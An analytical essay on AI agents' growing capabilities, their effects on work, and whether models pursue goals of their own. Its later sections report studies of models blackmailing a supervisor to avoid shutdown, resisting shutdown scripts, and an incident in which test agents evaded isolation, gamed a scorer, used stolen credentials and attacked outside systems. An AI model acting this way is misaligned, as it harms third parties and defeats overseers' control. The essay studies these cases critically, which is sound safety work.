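Time horizons have grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of the 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months.

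The most recent values are much less certain. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. It then reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly every task, METR can tell that its horizon is longer than those tasks but can't estimate how much longer.

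### Tests on real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, which ordinary jobs often lack. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, instead uses projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent at launch produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result is not a guide to late 2026. But it shows that in autumn 2025 an agent could have a horizon of several hours on software tasks and still fail at almost all of this freelance work.

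In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes the same gap in consumer products. OpenAI's chief product officer had said that in 2025 ChatGPT would begin doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport reports that ChatGPT Agent, one of the resulting products, spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Coding agents were already good at multi-step work, but he concludes that nothing comparable arrived for other jobs that year.

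In April 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor, with many collaborators, introduced CRUX, a project to run what they call open-world evaluations, which test AI on long, messy tasks. These tasks are hard to score automatically, and a researcher may learn more from watching how an agent gets stuck than from counting its successes, but this approach yields only a small sample.

Kirgis and colleagues used a similar approach to study research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers examined the agents' results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had much the same result.

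An agent can therefore write and run the experiments for a paper without producing research that specialists accept. But the study involved only two papers, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to satisfy. Stronger models have also come out since. The study is better evidence that AI can have engineering skill without research judgement than that it will continue to lack that judgement.

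### Software engineering

AI has taken over more of the work in programming than in any other large profession. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the company's own count, and it measures lines of code rather than work. If an engineer spent a day working out why customers were losing data and Claude then wrote the forty-line repair in a minute, Claude would have written all of the code but done a small part of the job.

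Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* describes an index Anthropic uses to rate how far it has automated its AI research and development. Claude led less than 1 percent of this work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, where leading means carrying tasks from beginning to end under human supervision. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90 percent of the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders should treat the level with caution, but the rise over six months is large enough that it probably reflects some real change.

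Narayanan and Kapoor expect programmers to remain necessary even if AI writes all the code. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan described cognitive work as a "decide, execute, deliver sandwich". He thinks each layer makes up roughly a third of the job.

Suppose a clinic wants fewer patients to miss appointments. Somebody first has to decide whether to use text reminders, a deposit or longer opening hours, and what a reminder may reveal about a patient's health. Writing the reminder program is execution. Delivery includes connecting it to the clinic's records, checking that it doesn't text the wrong people, keeping it running, and taking responsibility when something goes wrong.

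If AI cut execution time to zero and the rest stayed the same, an engineer could finish only 50% more projects. Narayanan argues that AI is shrinking execution, the middle layer of the work, while the other two layers expand to fill the time saved. He adds that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps a little more slowly than before.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) partly tests this model with data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the important decisions in each session, separated planning (what to do) from execution (how to do it), and judged who had made each one. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions.

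This roughly matches the top two layers of the sandwich, though Claude made about 30 percent of the decisions that Narayanan assigns to people. The study leaves out sessions in which Claude ran without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of its activity. People presumably decide least in those sessions, so the 70 percent figure probably overstates their share of planning across everything Claude Code does.

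The quality of people's decisions affected the results. Users who seemed new to a subject set off about five actions per prompt, compared with 12 for experts. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Expertise here meant knowledge of the problem more than of programming. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert, even if they have never written a script. In sessions that produced code, people in every large occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers.

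AI translated Bun into another programming language in 11 days, an extreme case of delegated execution. The existing program left little to decide, and it made delivery easier because engineers could compare how the two versions behaved. Neither advantage exists when AI writes a clinic's first program.

Delivery is harder to measure. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues fits Narayanan's account, because AI raised the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases. This gap could mean that delivery needs people, or only that companies haven't automated it yet.

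### Firms organised around AI

Mounk raised this second possibility with Narayanan. Today's agents may be unable to judge which problems are worth solving or test code against a company's needs, he said, but they might learn to within three, five or ten years. Existing companies also want an employee they can blame for an outage, and they find it hard to change, but new companies built around AI might organise themselves to need much less human judgement. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a larger transformation.

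Anthropic is probably the closest example of such a company that researchers have studied. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) found that by August, agents working interactively with employees were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked. Output per person had risen in programming, sales and contract processing. Junior technical positions also made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that this share fell from 27 to 9 percent, which is what one would expect if juniors had mostly done the execution.

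People had nevertheless become the bottleneck. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues describe staff turning to "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor their agents. Business Today reports that meta-work rose from 10 percent of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, and that agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, gives the same figure as a share of delays, which is a weaker claim, and adds that the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

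Other firms are also reorganising. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. The most valuable uses often involved redesigning roles and workplaces around AI. This supports Mounk's claim that today's arrangements are not fixed. It also fits the history of electricity, since factories gained most after their owners redesigned them.

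So far, reorganising around AI has changed what people do more than it has removed them. Anthropic's experience counts against the idea that firms keep people involved only because they are slow to adapt. The company has a strong commercial reason to show that its agents can work alone, yet they needed more supervision than its staff could provide. This can't refute Mounk, who was talking about agents that don't exist yet.

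### Why people still supervise

People might go on supervising AI because it makes mistakes, because somebody has to answer for the result, or because they want to stay involved. Better models would directly remove only the first reason.

When Pan and colleagues asked builders about their priorities, 38 percent put technical performance first, which includes reliability. Only 17 percent put compliance first, and 3 percent governance. This suggests that mistakes were the main reason for close supervision in 2025. Anthropic's staff also intervened less as Claude improved, which is consistent with this.

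But a firm needs evidence that an agent is reliable before it can safely stop checking its work, and a better model doesn't provide that evidence by itself. Programmers can run tests within minutes, but an insurer may discover an agent's mistake only when it loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed. A new model can even make an agent less reliable for a while, because teams have adjusted their instructions and software to how the old one behaved. Some interviewees kept older models running for this reason. An agent can also be unreliable because it does more than its instructions allow, which is a different failure from doing the assigned job badly.

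A customer who loses money wants compensation, and a regulator wants someone to question. An AI system can't pay damages or lose a licence, however good it is, but a company can be accountable for the system without having a person check every action. Waymo, for example, answers for accidents involving its driverless cars, though no employee approves each turn. Where failures are rare and measurable, a firm can accept liability for the whole system and insure against the losses.

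Narayanan's argument is therefore strongest where mistakes are hard to measure or where the law requires a named professional, as when an engineer signs off a bridge. Progress in AI would make such professionals' mistakes rarer, but changing who is liable would be up to legislators, courts and insurers, who might act sooner if the systems had a good record.

People may also choose to keep part of the work. A family might let an agent buy the groceries but still decide what to eat because they enjoy it. A firm might prefer employees who understand its products to a system that nobody there could repair. Pan and colleagues found that builders currently keep people involved because agents' work is hard to evaluate and requires specialist knowledge, but think human oversight could last as a deliberate design principle.

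Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that researchers should design "white-box" agents, which reveal their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that people can work with them. They imagine a world in which coding agents produce only the machine-readable form of a program, which engineers can run but can't easily read or change. They think such agents would replace engineers, whereas agents that write ordinary source code let engineers do more. They also want agents fast enough for real conversation, because if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, people would delegate to them rather than work with them.

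More capable AI wouldn't by itself remove people's preference for staying involved, but if Gwern's argument about competition is right, it could make that preference expensive for firms, though not for a family choosing its own dinner. A firm that kept people in the process would then need customers who valued their involvement or a law that required it.

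## Whether current models pursue goals of their own

When an agent does more than its instructions allow, it may be pursuing a goal nobody gave it or doing its assigned job in an unexpected way. The results often look the same, so researchers need a definition of a goal that they can test experimentally to tell the two apart.

### How one could tell

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and wants and will act sensibly on them. He called the third approach the intentional stance. It is impractical to predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in its chips, and few people could do it from the code. But an opponent who assumes that the program wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. For Dennett, having goals means being a system whose behaviour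 the intentional stance reliably predicts.

This is less generous than it may seem, because attributing wants to the chess program lets us predict moves that are very hard to foresee in any other way. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict anything that gravity doesn't already explain.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A thermostat, taken by itself, does not meet this definition. If an electrician wired a heating system so that switching it on cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. A person would notice and switch it off, and so meets the definition.

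The definition also suggests a way to test what goal a system has. Suppose a model can order food from two grocers, one that delivers 90 percent of orders and one that delivers 20 percent, and it uses the more reliable one. Researchers swap the two delivery records and let the model see the change. If it switches grocers, its choice depends on getting the food. If it doesn't, it may only have a habit. The researchers then keep the delivery rates fixed and change something the customer never asked about, such as how much computing time each site offers the model. A model that switched for the computing time, even when that meant the food didn't arrive, would be pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. This method works only if researchers think of the right thing to change.

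Everitt and colleagues measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has. A model can fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't apply one, and an ordinary test score mixes the two. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore judges a model's performance against its own capabilities. In simplified form, the idea is

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀)

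where *R* is the model's result, *R*₀ is the result of choosing at random, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the best result its abilities allow. Suppose two models have to find the cheapest week's groceries. The first reads prices and adds them up perfectly, so it could save $20 compared with a random choice, but it checks only a few shops and saves $12. It scores 0.6. The second misreads some prices, so its abilities would allow it to save only $10, and it saves $9. It scores 0.9, which makes it the more goal-directed model even though it saves less.

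Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks and found that most models were not fully goal-directed. That isn't necessarily a fault, since many ethical principles limit the means people may use to reach a goal. The measure covers only the goal the researchers assigned, so a low score might mean that the model lost track of the task, held back, or pursued a different goal.

A high score can also mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of a system's aims as the system becomes more capable. Bostrom had already warned that a system can behave well in pursuit of bad goals.

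### Whether models have stable preferences

One way to look for unassigned goals is to ask a model what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examines whether models merely repeat opinions or have values that fit together. The researchers collected models' choices across many scenarios and checked whether the choices fit one utility function, the kind of consistent score that Omohundro expected advanced systems to maximize.

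A few consistent choices prove little. Three outcomes form three pairs, and someone who flipped a coin to choose from each pair would still produce a consistent ranking 75 percent of the time. With ten outcomes, which form 45 pairs, the chance falls to about one in ten million. If a model's answers to hundreds of such questions mostly fit one ranking, something other than luck must explain it. *Utility Engineering* reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and concludes that correcting models' outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them.

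Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, cast doubt on a similar method. They examined surveys that claim to show which culture's values a model holds, and tested three assumptions behind them:

- *Stability*: the values belong to the model and don't result from how the survey was designed.
- *Extrapolability*: if a model agrees with a culture on a few issues, it will agree with it on others.
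- *Steerability*: a prompt can reliably make the model represent a particular culture.

They found significant limitations in the surveys and called for systematic checks on whether such results hold up.

Their work studied cultural values rather than utility functions, so it doesn't refute *Utility Engineering*, but it raises the possibility that a model's answers are consistent only within one style of question. Researchers could check by fitting the utility function to answers in one format and using it to predict the model's choices in another, preferably in a task where the model acts on its choices. A model that says it would rather save a forest than a museum has stated a preference, but it hasn't shown a goal if it has never spent any effort on forests. The persona explanation also predicts orderly answers, because a well-drawn character has consistent opinions.

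### Blackmail in a fictional office

Other researchers have put models in situations where they can act. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

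Anthropic extended this work in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested models from several companies. Models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to take actions such as blackmail and corporate espionage when they faced obstacles to their goals. In extreme scenarios, they took actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, and said it knew of no such case in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's account.

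In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute say they think studies of this kind often claim too much. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. They say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. An ape that makes the sign for "banana" may know a word or may have learned which gesture brings fruit, and an anecdote about the ape signing fits either explanation.

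The blackmail email is just as ambiguous. The model might have been protecting itself, continuing a familiar story, or protecting its assigned work. Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one detail at a time. Suppose a model blackmails the supervisor in 40 runs out of 100 when he plans to shut it down. If it still does so in 38 runs when he is only going on holiday, the threat of shutdown explains very little. If the number falls to two, shutdown matters, and experimenters can next tell the model that a successor will finish its work. The blackmail should then stop if the model was protecting its work, but continue if it was protecting itself.

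Anthropic found that several companies' models resorted to blackmail, so the behavior is unlikely to be a quirk of one product. The finding shows that models can choose a harmful action that nobody requested. Calling the reasoning "deliberate" is a stronger claim, because it assumes that the text a model writes before acting reliably explains why it acted.

### Models that avoided being switched off

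Thorstad describes a study by the research group Palisade (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) that tested resistance to shutdown in a plainer setting. Thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to call up each new one. Partway through, they received a warning that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

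The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the user's prompt told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 percent when it was told to allow shutdown even if this interrupted the task, and to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over literally any other instruction.

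Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had investigated the same behaviour in 2025. They added an explanation of how to comply to the strengthened shutdown instructions, telling three leading models to keep requesting the next task. The models stopped resisting completely. They also stopped when told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped.

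This second result is hard to reconcile with a desire to survive, because a model that cared about its own existence should have resisted more after learning that it would be wiped. The result fits a model that was trying to finish its maths problems and had conflicting instructions about what to prioritise. Thorstad adds that Palisade's task involved no significant harm, that one study of one task can't support broad conclusions, and that most of the resistance came from a single model.

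His last point is fair for the runs with explicit shutdown instructions. But when nobody had told them to allow shutdown, the three most capable models each resisted it about nine times in ten, and someone setting up an ordinary task may not think to mention it. The models got around an obstacle to an assigned task without being asked to, a kind of goal-directed behaviour that could cause trouble in other settings.

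Thorstad also explains how a system can have a goal and still give way. His dog wants to eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked, because its preference changes once its owner has spoken. GPT-5's fall to zero looks similar. Grok 4's behaviour shows that developers can't assume a model will give way when asked. All these models date from 2025, though, and the percentages may not hold for later ones.

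### Wrong goals or incoherence

If a model did have a goal of its own, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error.

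Suppose a model should order ten onions. If it orders seven every time, the bias is 3, the variance is zero, and all the error is systematic. A model with a settled preference for fewer onions would behave this way. If it orders five half the time and nine the other half, the average is still seven, so the squared bias is 9. The variance is 4 and the total error is 13, so the incoherence, which is the variance's share of the total error, is about 0.31. A model that scattered its orders evenly around ten would have an incoherence of 1.

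Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks in which agents fix bugs in real software, and questions about safety. They generally ran each question at least 30 times. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might have explained the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar.

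Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

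Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure, incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. For example, if a small model has a total error of 100, of which 40 is variance, and a large model has a total error of 10, of which 8 is variance, incoherence doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while variance falls from 40 to 8.

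The tasks were also unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. They had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives suited the tasks reasonably well. They warn that if developers train capable models on a badly specified objective, such as passing tests by any means, the resulting bias could become the main source of error, because the other sources shrink as models improve.

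They also found that when they averaged o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They doubt that this would help an agent acting in the world, since it usually can't undo an action and try again. However, a group of agents might correct errors by checking one another's work.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to attack a target program through one specified flaw, and according to the instructions, any other approach would fail. About 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be attacked in the permitted way.

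Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

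Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. A month earlier, in late July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

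The agents already had a way to produce passing answers without doing the assigned work. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, says they found it within four hours. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way, so they spent days trying to get around that check. Fernández-Macías writes in Social Europe that no such check existed and that the answers would have received full marks.

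Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The system labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It judged that about 60 percent mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

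These labels may be unreliable. The labelling system ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the researchers didn't have time to check its labels carefully. They also found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

The agents' actions support the general conclusion, though. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test programs and assigned others to find out. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Another planned an experiment that might have helped the group, estimated the risk to its own task, and dropped the plan. Both changed course when they expected their actions to have different effects, as Kenton and colleagues' definition requires.

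The incident also qualifies *The Hot Mess of AI*. Individual agents made many mistakes and sometimes worked against each other, but hundreds of them kept to one broad purpose for days. They reproduced one another's results, which may have given them a check on errors that a single agent lacks. The test's goal was also easy to get wrong, because agents could earn the score by methods that weren't permitted.

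### Civilizations or computer code

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told this story to a wide audience in a post called *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He wrote of a conspiracy and of agents that sacrificed themselves, and compared two of the coordinating agents to Philip II of Macedon and Alexander the Great.

The Bloomberg columnist Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that nothing shows the agents felt emotion or understood mortality. She prefers OpenAI's explanation, which was reward hacking, extreme persistence on difficult tasks and unauthorized communication. She says a virus also does complex, coordinated things, but people aren't tempted to attribute motives to it because it doesn't use words. She thinks Patel's language distracts from OpenAI's failures, including not acting on warning signs it had seen months earlier. The lawyer Rahul Matthan argues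 in Mint that the agents were only finding the shortest path through the obstacles between them and their evaluation.

Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" and "motivation" for behaviour that is hard to make sense of without them. This is close to Dennett's argument, and Dennett's test is whether such a word helps predict behaviour. By that test, Patel is justified in speaking of intentions, but not of bravery or death. Saying that an agent wanted to learn about the scorer helps predict that it would leave a system that held no information about scoring, while calling it a brave comrade predicts nothing further.

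His critics rely on the language of intention too. Persistence means continuing toward something, and a system that looks for a way around obstacles is goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Matthan's description also omits some of the evidence. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing their evaluation to gather information for others, which was not the shortest path through it.

Olson is right that OpenAI was responsible for its safeguards, but this doesn't settle what the agents were doing. The news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A company can be at fault both for training a system to pursue the wrong thing and for failing to contain it.

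### Obedience, not rebellion

Fernández-Macías accepts that the agents pursued a goal but denies that it was their own. He calls the incident "obedience, not rebellion" because he thinks the agents broke out of their test environment to serve an assigned goal more perfectly. He writes that agents with goals of their own would have questioned an absurd task or broken out to be free.

He is right that it wasn't a rebellion. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to fool the automatic scorer, but only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. As far as the investigation shows, the agents also didn't use their access to keep themselves running.

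"Obedience" fits less well, because the instructions allowed only one method and the agents knew it. One noted that the user had authorized only the target program, not Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". They were working toward the score they expected to receive instead of following their instructions. Similarly, few managers would call an employee obedient for falsifying sales figures to earn a bonus, even though the company set the target.

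The agents that gave up their own tasks to help other agents cheat are a further difficulty, since nobody had assigned them the other agents' tasks. Fernández-Macías answers that developers had trained these models to coordinate and that such systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves. Wijk and colleagues report a similar suggestion from one researcher but did not investigate it. Many of the agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. At least one, however, had a very large budget left and hesitated before other agents persuaded it. Training may explain why the agents were willing to help, but helping others cheat was still not part of their assignment.

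His argument that a real agent would have sought freedom assumes that its goals would resemble a prisoner's. A system whose only goal was a high score would have no use for freedom unless freedom raised the score.

### The agents that refused

A minority of agents reportedly refused, on ethical grounds, to join the attack. Fernández-Macías, who uses the capacity to refuse as his test of agency, attributes these refusals to statistical variation because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others.

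The numbers are consistent with that explanation. During the main period of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board and more than 90 percent joined in. If each had a 1 percent chance of refusing for no particular reason, about five would have refused. Some of the agents that didn't join may have been doing something else rather than refusing. Wijk and colleagues describe only one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out entirely.

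They describe other agents that held back in part, and these cases are more informative. One had enough access to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to because of the ethical risk, but went on using stolen credentials. Another considered writing to the owner of a private dataset and asked the group for permission. A third agent vetoed the message because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it complied. In these cases the agents held back from actions that would damage systems or deceive somebody, which looks more like a response to reasons than like chance.

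Three or four examples can't establish a pattern, especially when an AI system helped find them in a very large set of records. Giving many copies the same choice while varying the likely harm would help show whether there is one, since chance alone couldn't explain refusals becoming more common as the harm increased.

His claim that these systems have "nothing to overcome" already looks doubtful. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Its written reasoning, at least, included an objection and reasons that outweighed it. The text might only imitate how people talk themselves into things, but that would need evidence.

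Such objections seldom changed what the agents did. A search of the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, but none of them alerted anyone. Any weight the agents gave to the interests of Hugging Face or OpenAI was usually too small to outweigh the score.

### Goal-directed behaviour and goals of their own

Current models are goal-directed, though to different degrees. The agents in the July incident kept finding new ways to reach the same outcome in a situation that no one had designed, which is better evidence of goal-directedness than a model trying a second grocer. The incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured limits how long a single agent can keep pursuing a goal, and most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested did less than their abilities allowed. Neither result is evidence that the models only appear to pursue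 goals.

The evidence that models have goals of their own is weaker, and its strength varies with the supposed goal. Little evidence supports a settled desire to survive. Resistance to shutdown disappeared when the DeepMind researchers explained the situation, and some of the July agents knowingly ended their own runs. The blackmail experiments are consistent with such a desire but also with other explanations.

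Two other goals are better candidates. The July agents sought a passing score by means their instructions ruled out, and some helped other agents even when this set back their own tasks. No user asked for either, and OpenAI presumably didn't intend them, although its training probably produced both. Barandiaran's strict standard would exclude them because of that origin. They qualify under the looser test, which counts a shopping system's accidental habit of hoarding tinned fish as its own goal.

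They also seem to have lasted longer than a single conversation. OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, and Fernández-Macías reports that the agents rebuilt their way of coordinating after the company wiped the earlier channels. This suggests that training had strengthened a tendency, rather than that one set of agents happened to take up a role.

But in both periods the agents were assigned tasks and scored on them. Nobody has shown that the same models would look for other agents to help, or for scorers to fool, while doing ordinary work they could finish honestly. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The July incident is good evidence that models can acquire unwanted goals within a task, but until someone investigates both questions, it does little to show that they carry those goals into everything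 else they do.

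## Whether the early predictions failed

In 2023 language models could pass professional exams but did little unless asked. The theorists who had forecast machines with drives seemed wrong to many readers. By the end of 2026, after agents had spent days trying to trick a scoring program, the same forecasts looked more plausible. Judging them fairly requires comparing what each author claimed with the evidence at both dates.

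### A dispute about the word "agency"

One commenter on Herd's 2023 post, *AGI isn't just a technology*, had followed the tool debate since Karnofsky started it and had almost accepted that tools would become agents. The commenter changed their mind because language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency" for such intelligent systems. The commenter wrote that alignment theorists had never predicted this gap between intelligence and agency, and ought to re-examine the theoretical models that had misled them.

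Gwern replied that language models showed "an enormous amount of agency" and produced plans without being asked. People, who are agents, had written the models' training text, so learning to predict it was a kind of behavioural cloning, in which a program learns to act by imitating recorded actions. Developers were also rushing to give models the ability to act. Someone had connected an OpenAI model to a computer's command line in June 2020, and by 2023 OpenAI's plug-ins let its models browse the web, run code and make phone calls. Gwern wrote that all this was "exactly as predicted".

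The commenter suggested that they understood agency differently. In the commenter's view, a model would use tools if somebody supplied them, but it had no visible drive to change the world to its liking. Models "react to stimuli, then go silent again", the commenter wrote.

Gwern was describing multi-step agents and the imitation of people who plan, while the commenter was looking for goals of the model's own, so they could both be right about GPT-4. The ambiguity in "agent" was old. Under Karnofsky's 2012 objection, the comment *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* had proposed that an agent has its own goals and a tool has goals set by someone else. It then asked what this could mean for machines, since a programmer might give both the same goal.

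The commenter's complaint about the theorists was partly fair. Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about systems that already had goals, and their arguments gave no reason to expect a program that could discuss law and chemistry but waited for each question. Herd answered that if agency is an advantage, developers will add it to whatever other improvements come first. That defence is reasonable, but it implies that the theory didn't predict whether agency or the other improvements would come first.

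### "Both were fairly wrong"

In April 2023, Ben West asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum to assess the old predictions, in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* JP Addison wrote that both sides "were fairly wrong". He said single systems had turned out to be useful for many more things than the tool camp expected, but were also "extremely non-agentic".

The first half is a little harsh on Karnofsky, who had been writing about a tool with general intelligence. When Addison reread Karnofsky, he noted that Karnofsky had made the quite narrow argument that AI doesn't have to be an agent, which seemed to describe 2023 well.

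The second half was a bigger problem for Gwern. Addison had expected a system to need agency to become so generally capable, and Gwern had argued in an essay that systems limited to computation would be less intelligent because "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". But GPT-4 had acquired most of its knowledge from a fixed collection of text. Another participant quoted a later note in which Gwern counted imitation as a form of reinforcement learning too. This saves the claim, but if predicting what people wrote counts as learning to act, almost any model trained on human writing would confirm the theory, and it is hard to say what would count as a tool.

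Habryka, another participant, disputed that the models were non-agentic. He argued that they were predicting people and that Bing's chatbot had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Addison replied that GPT-4 was agentic compared with a rock but much less agentic than he expected of an AI that could pass a law school admission test. Testers at ARC Evals, the group that became METR, apparently had to coax it through steps that should have needed only rudimentary agency.

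### The broom and the cauldron

Soares made a more specific claim in a 2017 talk at Google, when he was MIRI's executive director. MIRI published the text as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He used the example of the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom floods the workshop. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI.

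Soares imagined that Mickey had written a program for the broom. The program gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and the broom looks for actions that maximize its expected score. Mickey also cares about other things, but he left them out of the program. Soares suggested a fuller list that included −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death and +0.2 if the result is funny.

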